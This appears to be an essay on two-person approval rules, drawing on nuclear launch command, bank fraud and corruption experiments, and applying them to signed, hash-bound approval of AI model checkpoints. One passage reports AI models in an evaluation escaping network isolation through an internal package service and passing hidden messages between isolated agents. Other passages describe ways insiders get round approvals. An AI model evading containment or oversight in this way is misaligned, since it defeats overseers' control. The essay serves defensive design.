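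The treatment of an accomplice who confesses also matters. In *Bringing good and bad Whistle-blowers to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), the briber and the official could each report the other. When both faced the same punishment, the option to report had mixed effects, and it made the remaining corrupt relationships more stable. One likely reason is that each partner could threaten to expose the other. Leniency for the official offset the harm. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* is more skeptical and uses both leniency and the four-eyes principle as examples of anti-corruption measures that can be costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. A company that wants approvers to come forward should probably promise milder treatment to those who report early, and make sure the person who proposed the scheme can't use the same promise as a threat.

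Requiring approval from another department can reduce both shared gains and friendship between the requester and the approver. In Weisel and Shalvi's experiment, paying player B a fixed amount roughly halved the reported matches, and an approver whose pay doesn't depend on the team's deadline is in a similar position. An outsider is also less likely to be a close friend of the requester, though *Friend or foe* suggests that distance won't help much against a bribe. However, someone from another department may not understand the change, so the requester could deceive them instead of recruiting them. For a risky change to an AI model, a developer could ask for one approval from a teammate who knows the work and another from someone outside the team, though this takes a third person's time.

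## Rank, orders and social pressure

An approver who notices a problem still has to refuse the change, which can be harder. Suppose an approver notices 90% of bad changes but refuses only half of those, because the requester is senior or a friend. The company then stops 45% of its bad changes. Training the approver to notice every bad change would raise this to only 50%. If the approver instead felt free to refuse 90% of the bad changes they already notice, the company would stop 81%.

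Superiors sometimes order people to go along with something they doubt, or make it clear that they won't be promoted if they refuse. *Banking and Bookkeeping* reports that whistleblowers at the Singapore subsidiary of Wirecard, the German payments company that was missing €2.1 billion, said they were under orders to falsify the accounts.

A colleague of equal rank has no such power, but refusing their request can feel like accusing them of carelessness or dishonesty, and the two still have to work together the next day.

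A whole group can also get into the habit of taking shortcuts. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the airmen involved in the flight from Minot had replaced the official procedures with their own informal checklist. A newcomer to such a unit may learn the shortcut as the normal way to do the job, and anyone who insists on the full procedure delays everyone else.

These pressures need different remedies. An approver who doesn't report to the requester's boss has less to fear from that boss, but may still not want to offend a requester who is a friend. Assigning a stranger avoids that problem, but a stranger from the same unit probably has the same bad habits.

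### Why the rule does not bind the president

Either of the two officers who launch a Minuteman missile can stop the other by refusing to turn a key, but the president can order a launch without anyone's agreement. William Perry, Secretary of Defense from 1994 to 1997, told Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that his consent was not necessary, though many people believe it is required. The president could go ahead even if everyone in the room objected.

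The military's senior officers don't have a veto either. In a 2021 memorandum cited by the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley, then the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, placed himself in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. He would join a conference to authenticate the president's order and make sure the president understood its implications. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said at a 2017 committee hearing that there was no way to revoke an order once the president had given it and the military had verified it.

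For a time, under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States could not use an atomic bomb against a third country without Britain's consent. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, traces the president's sole authority to August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Harry Truman ordered that nobody drop another bomb without his express permission. The National Security Council made this formal policy in September 1948. Truman wanted to keep the decision away from the military, which he thought would treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. Sole authority therefore began as a restraint on other people, much like the two-person rule.

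The main argument today for letting the president alone order a nuclear launch is speed. Missiles from Russia could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that time. After the military had detected and assessed an attack, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch before the warheads landed. A second official might be asleep, out of contact or dead. Supporters also argue that if two people had to agree, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate, or might try to prevent retaliation by killing one of them.

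The third argument is that elected civilians, not generals, should control nuclear weapons. In *NC3 Decision Making*, a paper on who should be able to order nuclear use, Wellerstein (2019) agrees but points out that two civilians could share the decision. He adds that depending on generals to refuse a bad order would itself weaken civilian control.

The case for speed is strong when missiles are already on their way, but much weaker when the president wants to use nuclear weapons first, because then there may be hours or days to consult someone. The United States has never ruled out using them first.

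People who trust the present system often expect the military to disobey an insane order. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, and the laws of war require an attack to be necessary and proportionate. But the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to discussion and a modified order than to a refusal. James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's last Secretary of Defense, was reportedly so worried about Nixon that he told commanders to check any unusual orders with him first. If so, he created an unofficial second approval that depended on officers' willingness to delay the president's order. Wellerstein considers an unofficial veto perhaps the worst arrangement, because nobody knows in advance whether it will work. He also asks why people who count on such a veto don't want to make it official.

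### Major Hering's question

Major Harold Hering flew rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War, then began training as a missile launch officer in 1973. He told Radiolab that he was satisfied with the checks on the launch crew. Both officers carried sidearms, and he said he would not have turned his key even if his partner had pointed a gun at him. But when a class discussed a first strike, he realized nobody had told the trainees about any checks on the president. After class he asked the instructor how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president.

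The instructor asked Hering to put the question in writing. In his letter, Hering said he would turn his key, but with "a conflict of conscience" unless he knew what checks existed. The Air Force removed him from the course about six days before graduation. His superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he had no need to know the answer. Hering recalled that an officer hearing his case offered to tear up the question and forget the matter, but he declined.

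Hering later asked for a different job, but the Air Force instead withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel, took him off flight status, permanently disqualified him from its reliability program and withdrew his top secret clearance. A board recommended his discharge in January 1975, and he left the service that year. People usually say that the Air Force discharged him, while Hering says it ordered him to retire after he exhausted his appeals. He became a truck driver and later a counselor. In Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), he told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum that he thought he had acted properly "but felt shame."

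General Russell Dougherty, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, gave a different account. He said the record showed that Hering repeatedly agreed to turn his key but added a condition each time, such as having to believe that the order was legal or the launch necessary. Hering flatly denied saying this. His letter is closer to his own account, since he promised in it to obey. But he also wrote that he might one day receive an unlawful order, and a commander could reasonably worry about what he would do then.

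The Air Force had a serious reason for wanting officers without such doubts. Sonya McMullen, a launch officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that nuclear deterrence fails if an enemy doubts that the crews will respond. If every officer decided whether a war was justified, the threat to retaliate would be much less credible. Wellerstein expects most people to accept that an officer in a launch center shouldn't make that judgment, whatever they think of how the Air Force treated Hering. But then someone higher up should be able to make it. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* lists the ethical and legal burden on junior officers among the problems with sole authority.

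So Hering was free to refuse his partner, but not an authenticated order from above. Similarly, an approver whose only job is to confirm that a request came from the boss can't block a terrible decision by the boss.

### Who could be the second official?

Several proposals would give someone a formal veto over the president, at least for the first use of nuclear weapons. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill that would require a declaration of war by Congress that expressly authorized the strike. A version was before Congress again in 2025. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a vote by a committee of senior members of Congress. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter would require any launch to have the consent of the first two officials in the line of succession, usually the vice president and the Speaker of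 the House. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the Attorney General confirm that the order is legal. A simpler plan would give a veto to the Secretary of Defense, who many people think already has one.

An important difference between these proposals is whether the president could get rid of someone who refused.

| Who would have to agree | Could the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|
| Congress | No |
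| A committee of congressional leaders | No |
| Vice president and Speaker of the House | No |
| Attorney General | Yes |
| Secretary of Defense | Yes |

In October 1973, the year Hering began his training, President Nixon ordered his Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and the order passed to his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, who also refused and lost his job. The next official in line, Robert Bork, fired the prosecutor. The two refusals delayed Nixon by only a few hours, because he could keep giving the order until someone obeyed.

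Requiring approval from officials the president can't dismiss, such as members of Congress, has other weaknesses. Wellerstein doubts that Congress would ever agree to a first strike, and thinks that just asking for approval could cause an international crisis. Legislators also aren't always more cautious than presidents. *A Sobering Duty*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that presidents were mostly horrified by the plans for nuclear war and tried to avoid using the weapons. A small group can act faster than a large one, but its members may talk each other into a bad decision. In a large group, each member may feel less responsible for the decision.

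The proposal by Gronlund, Wright and Fetter avoids delays by letting the president decide alone if the other two people can't be reached in time. This also reduces an enemy's incentive to kill one of them. It is probably the best of the five proposals, because it requires only two other people and neither owes their job to the president, although a vice president may be a close political ally.

Other nuclear powers appear to have some form of shared control, though outsiders know few details. In France, the president reportedly holds half the codes and a senior military officer holds the other half. In Russia, at least two of the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff have to authorize a strike. Israel reportedly requires the prime minister and the defense minister to agree, and if one person holds both jobs, another minister takes the second role. China is believed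 to require the heads of two committees to agree, but the same person currently leads both and can meet the requirement alone.

The argument has continued during the war with Iran. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warn that the war has increased the risk that the president will make an unwise nuclear decision.

### Officers who arranged to act alone

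Daniel Ellsberg studied nuclear command posts in the Pacific around 1960 as a RAND Corporation analyst. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalled that the posts had a two-man rule to stop one duty officer from sending an authenticated order alone. But officers told him privately that they had worked out ways around the rule, so that one of them could act if the other was away or incapacitated.

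As Ellsberg told it, these officers shared codes and combinations because they feared that a genuine order would arrive while one of them was missing and they would fail to carry it out. They had no plan to start a war. Each probably trusted the other, and refusing to share would have suggested otherwise. Sharing was a favor between colleagues and, if it was as common as Ellsberg believed, a habit of the whole organization.

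It is hard to confirm how many posts had such arrangements, because Ellsberg published this account more than half a century after the conversations and officers had good reason not to write the arrangements down. The account is believable partly because the two-person rule made the officers' main task harder. A unit that has to act at any hour needs enough qualified people on duty or an official way to replace a missing partner. Without either, conscientious staff may make their own arrangements, which someone with worse intentions could also use.

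### Cheating at Malmstrom

Some habits of cutting corners start with pressure from superiors. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly test. Investigators looking into drug use had found that one officer texted answers to 16 others. Another 17 then admitted that they had at least known about the sharing, bringing the number of officers implicated to 34.

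By the end of March, the Air Force had identified 100 officers, about half of the base's launch officers, as possibly involved, and had cleared nine of them. Nine commanders lost their posts, and the colonel in charge of the missile wing resigned. Investigators held these commanders responsible for poor oversight, but did not find that they had taken part in the cheating or known about it.

The official investigation, led by Lieutenant General James Holmes, put much of the blame on a demand for perfection. Officers needed 90% to pass, but because commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, many felt that anything below 100% could harm their careers. Most didn't need to cheat to pass. When the Air Force retested launch officers at all three of its missile bases that January, about 95% passed.

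The officers at Malmstrom had promised to report each other's failings, but few did, and the Air Force learned about the cheating by accident. Reporting a colleague would have damaged that person's career, and perhaps those of dozens of friends, over a practice that many of them considered harmless. The cheating was on written tests, so it doesn't show that anyone at Malmstrom would have helped a partner launch a missile without an order.

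Commanders also discouraged honesty by treating small errors as serious failures. AI developers could cause the same problem if they judged engineers by how often an approver turned down their changes. Approvers would know that each refusal hurt a colleague and might approve doubtful changes out of kindness.

### Did one officer stop a nuclear torpedo?

The best-known refusal in nuclear history took place aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the submarine surface. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the usual version, in which the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

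Arkhipov was chief of staff of the brigade to which B-59 belonged, not the submarine's second-in-command, as popular accounts often say. That description makes his refusal sound like defiance of a superior, but he held the same naval rank as Savitsky, the submarine's commander, and wasn't one of his ordinary subordinates. He was also respected for his conduct during a reactor accident on another submarine, K-19, the year before. If he did object, he was in a much better position to do so than a junior officer would have been.

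Historians are less sure that Arkhipov cast a deciding vote. The story comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intelligence team on board. Orlov recalled that an exhausted Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, then calmed down and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. Orlov's account describes a conversation rather than a formal veto. Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky gave the order.

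In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns nearby, which could easily have looked like an attack. He did not say he had vetoed a launch. Testimony also conflicts over whether any rule required three officers to agree, or whether the captain needed an order from Moscow.

Arkhipov may well have helped to calm Savitsky, but the evidence is too weak to show that a three-person rule prevented a nuclear war. In Orlov's account, Savitsky listened to someone he couldn't order to be quiet. This supports choosing approvers who have the standing to argue with the requester, whether or not they hold a formal veto.

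### Barings and its star trader

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank. He managed both the traders and the office that settled and recorded their trades. He hid his losses in account 88888, and they had passed £800 million by the time the bank collapsed in February 1995. The clerks who should have questioned his trades worked for him, so refusing to process one would have meant confronting their own manager.

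People outside Singapore could have stopped Leeson. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors warned that he could override the controls because he was in charge of both trading and settlement. They recommended that he give up several duties, including supervising the settlement staff and signing off the reconciliations of the bank's records against outside ones. The inquiry by Britain's Board of Banking Supervision found that managers still had not made these changes when the bank failed. Staff in London also kept sending him large sums without finding out exactly what they were for.

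Leeson was junior to these managers and couldn't give them orders. He had influence because he appeared to make a lot of money. Anderson blames the managers' desire for the bonuses that Leeson's apparent profits earned them, and adds that nobody at Barings wanted to think their star dealer might be a crook. He connects this to research on how people avoid information that would cause them pain, stress or extra work. The bonuses gave the managers a share in the gains, as in the bribery experiments, but people who gain nothing can also be reluctant to doubt a star. Colleagues might review a strange change from an engineer known for brilliant work just as leniently, because they assume they have misunderstood it.

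Controls also fail, Anderson writes, when "helpful subordinates or authoritarian managers" bypass them to get work done. The helpful subordinates are easy to overlook because nobody has threatened them. An assistant who approves a payment on a manager's behalf before a deadline may be proud of having helped. Telling managers not to bully their staff won't prevent this. Staff also need to know that their manager wants them to refuse, and the manager can show this most convincingly by thanking someone whose refusal delayed the manager's own request.

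### What makes refusal possible

A separate reporting line helps most against orders. Neither the requester nor anyone who depends on the requester's project should manage the approver or decide the approver's pay and promotion. At Barings, settlement clerks who reported to London would have had less to fear from Leeson. But they would still have needed London managers who were willing to listen, and what happened to the auditors' warning makes it doubtful that they would have had them. The requester also shouldn't be able to do what Nixon did and replace an approver who refuses.

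Protection from retaliation has to cover more than dismissal. Hering lost his place on his course, his promotion, his flight pay and his clearance before he lost his career, and the Air Force could present each step as an ordinary personnel or security decision. Anderson notes in *Banking and Bookkeeping* that employees who expose corporate fraud often get fired. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave them legal protection, but an approver who declines a routine request isn't reporting a crime, so a company should probably have its own rule as well. For example, someone outside the approver's team could review any demotion, transfer or loss of access that follows soon after a refusal.

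Finally, a refusal should take effect without a justification. Someone who has to prove that a change is dangerous before blocking it will tend to approve it when uneasy, especially if the requester is more senior or argues better. The requester should have to make the case, and "I don't understand this well enough" should be a sufficient answer. Silence should also count as a refusal. If a system automatically approves requests after 24 hours without a reply, a nervous approver can let a bad change through by not answering.

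The approver should usually explain the refusal later, because an honest requester needs to know what to fix. The refusal must stay on the record so that the requester can't quietly take the same request to someone easier to persuade.

Unexplained refusals can block good changes, since an approver may be mistaken, lazy or involved in a feud. For most changes to an AI model, a day's delay while a third person reviews the disagreement is much less damaging than a harmful release. That third person should not report to the requester either, and should sign any decision to overrule the refusal. Finding such a person is hardest when the requester is the chief executive, because everyone else in the company ultimately reports to them.

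## Enforcing a second approval in software and model pipelines

Company rules are enough to make an honest engineer ask a colleague for approval, but stopping a dishonest one requires that the machines running the model load only files that a second person has approved. Software companies built such systems to control code, and much of the design also works for AI models, because deploying a model likewise involves specifying which files machines load.

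### From proposal to serving

Suppose Priya wants to replace the checkpoint behind a customer-service assistant, and Tom is one of the people who can approve the change.

1. Priya submits the new weights and the settings that go with them. Her account lets her propose a change but not put it into service.
2. The release system computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes in a "manifest", and computes a hash of the manifest. This last hash identifies the whole proposal. The system records it, with Priya's name, in a log that neither she nor Tom can edit.
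3. Tom fetches the files that match the hash and examines them. If he is satisfied, he signs a statement that names the hash, the service it is for and the date the approval expires. Anyone can check his digital signature, but only someone with his private key can produce it. The system would reject his approval if he had also made the request.
4. Before loading the files, the serving machine recomputes the hash from what it actually received. It loads them only if it finds a valid approval for that hash and that service.

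The fourth step makes software enforce the rule instead of relying on people to follow it. Google has published a description of its version, Binary Authorization for Borg, named after the system that assigns programs to machines in its data centers. It checks whether a program came from reviewed code and a trusted build process, mainly to stop an employee from using code that nobody else has seen to access users' data. If a service enforces the check, a program that fails won't start. Teams can also choose to only record failures, which helps them find problems before they turn on enforcement but doesn't block the programs that fail.

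The second approval should cover everything that affects the model's answers. If it covered only the weights, one person could change the settings alone. The approval also has to name the service, or someone could take a checkpoint approved for an internal experiment and serve it to the public.

The system also needs a hash function for which nobody can produce two files with the same hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to make a bad file that matched one Tom had already approved. Priya has an easier task because she creates both files. She can generate many harmless and harmful versions and look for one of each with the same hash. That takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 340 trillion trillion trillion, which is still far too many for any computer. The older SHA-1 is no longer safe against this attack. In 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute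 CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

Companies that distribute models can let their customers make the same comparison. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software lists the hash of each file in a model and signs the list, so a customer can tell whether anyone has altered a file since then. The signature identifies who released the model, but it doesn't show that two people agreed to the release unless the company's signing key requires two people to use it.

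### Why an edit must cancel the approval

If Tom's approval referred to a file name instead of a hash, Priya could wait for his signature and then save different weights under the same name. An approval attached to a proposal has the same weakness if the requester can still edit it. SLSA's documentation describes an attacker who sends a colleague a good change, gets it approved and then adds bad code. Software teams can prevent this with a setting that cancels approvals whenever somebody edits the change.

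An early version of SLSA didn't require a new approval when someone edited an approved change, because its developers thought the lost productivity would outweigh the added security. Their concern was reasonable, since an engineer who corrects a spelling mistake has to go back to the approver, and an approver who gets many such requests may stop reading them. The system can reduce the work by showing only what has changed since the last approval, so that a one-word edit to a text file takes seconds to review. This helps much less with model weights, because even a little more training can change billions of numbers.

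Some companies also use AI to speed up repeat reviews. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model, the company uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. These include minor updates to changes that people have already approved. The focus on less sensitive files matters because a requester who learned what Claude tends to overlook could get a person to approve a harmless change and then add harmful code as a "minor update".

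The pipeline also needs expiry dates on approvals or a list of cancelled ones. Otherwise, anyone who can start a deployment could bring back a checkpoint that the company withdrew after finding a dangerous flaw, because the old approval is genuine and the hash still matches.

Cancelling an approval may not take effect at once, because machines often store the result of a permission check instead of repeating the check for every request. Because of stored permission checks, OpenAI's central system for managing research jobs, Control Room, can take up to 35 seconds to stop a model's output after an order to halt, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI accepts this delay but is trying to reduce it to zero.

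### Splitting a signing key

Many companies sign releases with a single key. Anyone who copies that key can sign an unapproved model, and the serving machines will accept it. Banks protect the master keys of cash machines by splitting them into components, but the usual method needs every component, so one absent employee can delay the work. In 1979 Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently found ways to divide a key among several people so that any two can recover it, while one person alone learns nothing.

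Shamir's method works because two points determine a straight line. It uses arithmetic modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 11, for example, 13 becomes 2 and −5 becomes 6.

Suppose the secret is 7. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11).

The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0. The three holders receive its values at 1, 2 and 3:

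- *f*(1) = 10
- *f*(2) = 13, which becomes 2
- *f*(3) = 16, which becomes 5

Any two holders can work out the slope and follow the line back to zero.

| Holders | Slope | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 − 10 = −8, which becomes 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 1 and 3 | (5 − 10) ÷ 2 = 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − (2 × 3) = −4, which becomes 7 |

Alone, the first holder knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on up to 10 with a slope of 0. Every possible secret fits exactly one slope, and all 11 slopes were equally likely, so the share doesn't make any secret more likely than before. If the scheme used ordinary arithmetic and everyone knew that the slope was a positive whole number, a share of 10 would show that the secret was less than 10.

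Real schemes replace 11 with a prime number dozens of digits long. To require three people instead of two, the company can use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, to require *m* people, the company uses a curve whose highest power of *x* is *m* − 1.

Blakley's approach uses geometry in more dimensions, so it can give some people more authority than others. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the example that Britain might want any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals to be able to arm a weapon if the prime minister has been killed. Each minister gets a point on a secret line, and each general gets a point on a plane that contains the line. Two ministers can reconstruct the line, and either of the other groups can reconstruct the plane. Either the line or the plane is enough to find the code. An AI developer could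 use the same construction to let either two heads of security, or one head of security and two engineers, sign a release.

### Signing without assembling the key

A company could split its release-signing key into shares for five people and require any two of them to sign a new checkpoint. But if two holders combine their shares on one computer, that computer briefly has the whole key. An administrator who copied the key could sign anything from then on without a second person.

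Threshold signatures avoid this. Each holder uses a share to calculate part of the signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anyone assembling the key. In the example above, the secret equals twice the first share minus the second, modulo 11. Suppose signing a file requires multiplying the secret by a number that depends on the file, in this case 4. The first holder calculates 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, which is 3 modulo 11. The second calculates −2 × 4 = −8, which is also 3 modulo 11. The two parts add up to 6, which equals 7 × 4 = 28 modulo 11. In this simplified version, anyone who saw a holder's answer could work out the share, so real schemes also mix in fresh random numbers to hide the share.

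When an employee leaves, the company can replace the shares without changing the key. It picks another random line that passes through zero, such as 5*x*, and adds that line's values to the old shares. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 4, 1 and 9, and any two of the new shares still give 7. The departed employee's old share of 10 no longer works with a colleague's new one. Two old shares would still work together, so the remaining holders have to delete their old ones.

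A simpler alternative is to give each person an ordinary signing key and set the serving machines to require two signatures. The signatures then show who approved each release. A threshold signature looks the same whichever two people made it, so the company has to keep a separate record of who approved the release. The advantage of threshold signatures is that customers need to know only one public key, which stays the same when staff change.

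Both methods can fail if one person ends up with two people's powers. Anderson warns that a deputy shouldn't end up with both halves of a code when a commander dies, and that banks' delegation rules need the same care. A manager covering for a colleague on holiday could likewise acquire a second share. Splitting a key also doesn't help the signers judge what they are signing, and Bybit's thieves got the signatures they needed from the authorized signers.

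### Administrators

An administrator may be able to switch off the check, add a friend to the list of approvers, or log in to a serving machine and load a file by hand. On GitHub, a widely used service for storing code, administrators can bypass a review rule unless the company applies it to them too.

Changes to the approval system should therefore also need two people, at least one of them from outside the team that runs it. The log should go to a separate system that the approval system's administrators can't alter.

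Direct access to the machines is harder to control, since somebody has to repair them. Google removes most of this access by having engineers make changes through automated tools or through a proxy, a program that checks each command and can require a second person's approval before running it. In *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, its 2020 book for engineers, Google estimated that this approach could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Ordinary mistakes are far more common than sabotage, so a company may accept these controls to reduce outages even if it would reject them as a defense against its own staff.

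### Automated accounts

Software teams use automated accounts to update components, run tests and release new versions. If a program submits a new checkpoint every night and Tom approves it, the system records two accounts, but only one person has made a decision. The same is true if Priya tells an AI coding agent to write a change and then approves the agent's work.

SLSA version 1.2, released in late 2025, requires two-party review for its highest level of source-code security. Two trusted people must agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. They can be the submitter and a reviewer, or two reviewers. The second option covers changes that a program submits.

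An AI reviewer can catch errors, but it shouldn't count as the second person, especially if the requester can keep rewording the change until it passes. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding tool Codex to turn on Auto-Review, which looks for potentially dangerous operations and sends them back to the user. This gives a careless employee a chance to reconsider, but a malicious one could ignore the warning unless the system also alerted someone else.

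Automated accounts also need narrow permissions. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet by going through Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software components. They also wrote files to Artifactory to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The incident wasn't an attempt to replace a production model, but it shows why serving machines shouldn't load a file just because it is in the company's storage. If they did, any agent that could write to the storage could release a model. If the machines also required an approval tied to the file's hash, the agent could still leave a file there but couldn't make them load it.

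### Emergency overrides

If the assistant starts giving dangerous advice at 3 a.m., the engineer on duty may not be able to find an approver. Google's "breakglass" procedure lets engineers bypass Binary Authorization in an emergency and keeps a record for later review. Without an official override, engineers might create an unofficial one. Ellsberg met officers in the Pacific who had done this by sharing codes.

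A dishonest engineer can abuse an override by declaring a false emergency. Several limits make this riskier. The engineer has to give a reason, and the system immediately alerts people who don't report to them. The override covers one change and expires after a few hours. If nobody has approved the change by then, the system restores the last approved version. A company should also count its overrides, because a team that uses one every week has either too few approvers or a habit of avoiding them.

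One person should usually be able to stop a model without an override, even if restarting it takes two people, because a mistaken halt interrupts service for only a few hours.

The designers also have to decide what happens when the approval system fails. OpenAI stops its frontier research models if Control Room becomes unavailable. A public service that did this would go down for every user whenever its approval system failed. A reasonable compromise is to keep running the model that is already loaded and refuse to load anything new.

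### The NSA's two-person rule for administrators

Edward Snowden, a contractor with system administrator privileges at the US National Security Agency, copied a large number of classified documents and gave them to journalists in 2013. That June the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told the House Intelligence Committee that it would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. In August he said it would also cut the number of administrators by about 90%.

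The NSA told Congress in 2014 that a civilian employee had typed a password into Snowden's computer at his request, and that Snowden had captured it. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords. If the NSA's account is right, a rule that required approval from two accounts, without checking that two people had given it, might not have stopped him.

The Defense Department's inspector general examined seven of the agency's reforms in a classified August 2016 report. *The New York Times* later obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency had introduced two-person access controls for its data centers and machine rooms, but it didn't consistently lock the server racks and had no guidance on managing the keys. It had added a second login step for administrators, but hadn't extended this to all high-risk users.

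Three other reforms had gone worse. The agency had not fully installed the technology to monitor privileged users, and had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or the number of people allowed to transfer data. It could not show how many privileged users it had started with, because it no longer had the spreadsheets with that information.

Unlocked racks matter because a two-person rule at the door doesn't keep the two people together inside. One of them could open a rack while the other worked at the far end of the room. The Air Force avoids this by making each partner watch what the other does. The missing head count also matters, because an organization that doesn't know who has privileged access can't make sure the rule covers everyone who has it.

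The agency had strong reasons to succeed, because it had just suffered one of the largest leaks in its history and Congress was watching. Yet three years later it had only partly carried out the rule its director had announced within weeks of the leak.

### Copying weights and changing them

AI developers' security policies mostly address theft. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between confidentiality, which means keeping a model's weights secret, and integrity, which means keeping anyone from tampering with them. They think governments and companies pay too little attention to integrity.

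A control that works against theft may do nothing about tampering. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and data can leave at ten megabytes a second, copying them out takes more than two days, which gives the security team time to notice. But an insider who swaps one checkpoint for another inside the company doesn't need to send anything out. Similarly, requiring a second approval to read the weights won't stop someone who can change the setting that determines which weights the service loads.

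In July 2023, Anthropic called for two-party control of all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical production systems. Employees would instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic thought even small AI companies could do this, and said it was putting such controls in place itself. It also recommended the supply-chain security framework SLSA, so that a company could trace a deployed model back through each stage of its production.

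Anthropic's May 2025 report gives more detail about access than about changes. Anyone who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, explain why they need access, and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. For the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires signed changes, assigns teams to own the most critical parts, and requires extra reviews for "some changes". Outside companies that host its models must have multi-party code review and approval controls for model deployments. These controls restrict changes, but they don't amount to a published promise that two people approve every checkpoint swap. Anthropic also said it was still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

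The 2025 standard also covered only some insiders. Anthropic undertook to guard against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but not against "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have permanent access or can request temporary access. The excluded group therefore included the people who would ask a colleague to approve their access to the weights. A second approval still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic didn't claim that it would be enough.

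Some employees of cloud providers can also physically reach the machines that store a model's weights. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order someone to extract Claude's weights from their own data centers. An Anthropic security official replied that the company applies its protections in every cloud environment, and another employee said that this threat was outside the scope of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The two sides disagreed about whether a cloud provider's employees count as insiders. Their argument was about theft, but someone with physical control of a machine might also be able to tamper with the check that rejects unapproved files.

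The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's security now has to cover insider threats, and that the company recommends the whole industry guard against insiders, including chief executives. That recommendation is much harder to meet, since a chief executive can usually replace the people who run the approval system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, also provides for regular risk reports and external review of them.

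OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "multi-party approval" among the access controls that protect unreleased weights, alongside encryption, monitoring and detailed logs. It doesn't specify who the parties are, and it sets no separate approval rule for changing weights. If further training materially alters a model's capabilities, OpenAI commits to reassessing the risks and updating the model's safety report for European regulators. That would catch a large, acknowledged change, but not a small edit that somebody wanted to hide.

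OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a different kind of review. A model moves from research in isolated systems to use by employees, and then to public release. Before each move to wider use, OpenAI does a safety review of the model and its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward.

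These reviews involve more people than a two-person rule does and assess whether the model is safe enough for its next use. The approver of a single change decides only whether one file should replace another. A developer needs both checks, because someone could alter a model an hour after it passed its safety review. If the reviewers recorded the hash of the model they examined, the serving machines could reject any other version.

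Other developers also concentrate on theft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR's comparison of 12 companies' policies, describes weight security as keeping unauthorized people from accessing the weights. Google DeepMind's framework sets security levels by how hard it should be to copy a model's weights out of its systems. xAI's 2025 framework aims to stop a motivated attacker without government backing from stealing its models' weights, though the company's best-known insider problem was a prompt change that got around its review process. A safety framework may not cover all of a company's practices. Google, for example, also enforces reviews of production code through Binary Authorization.

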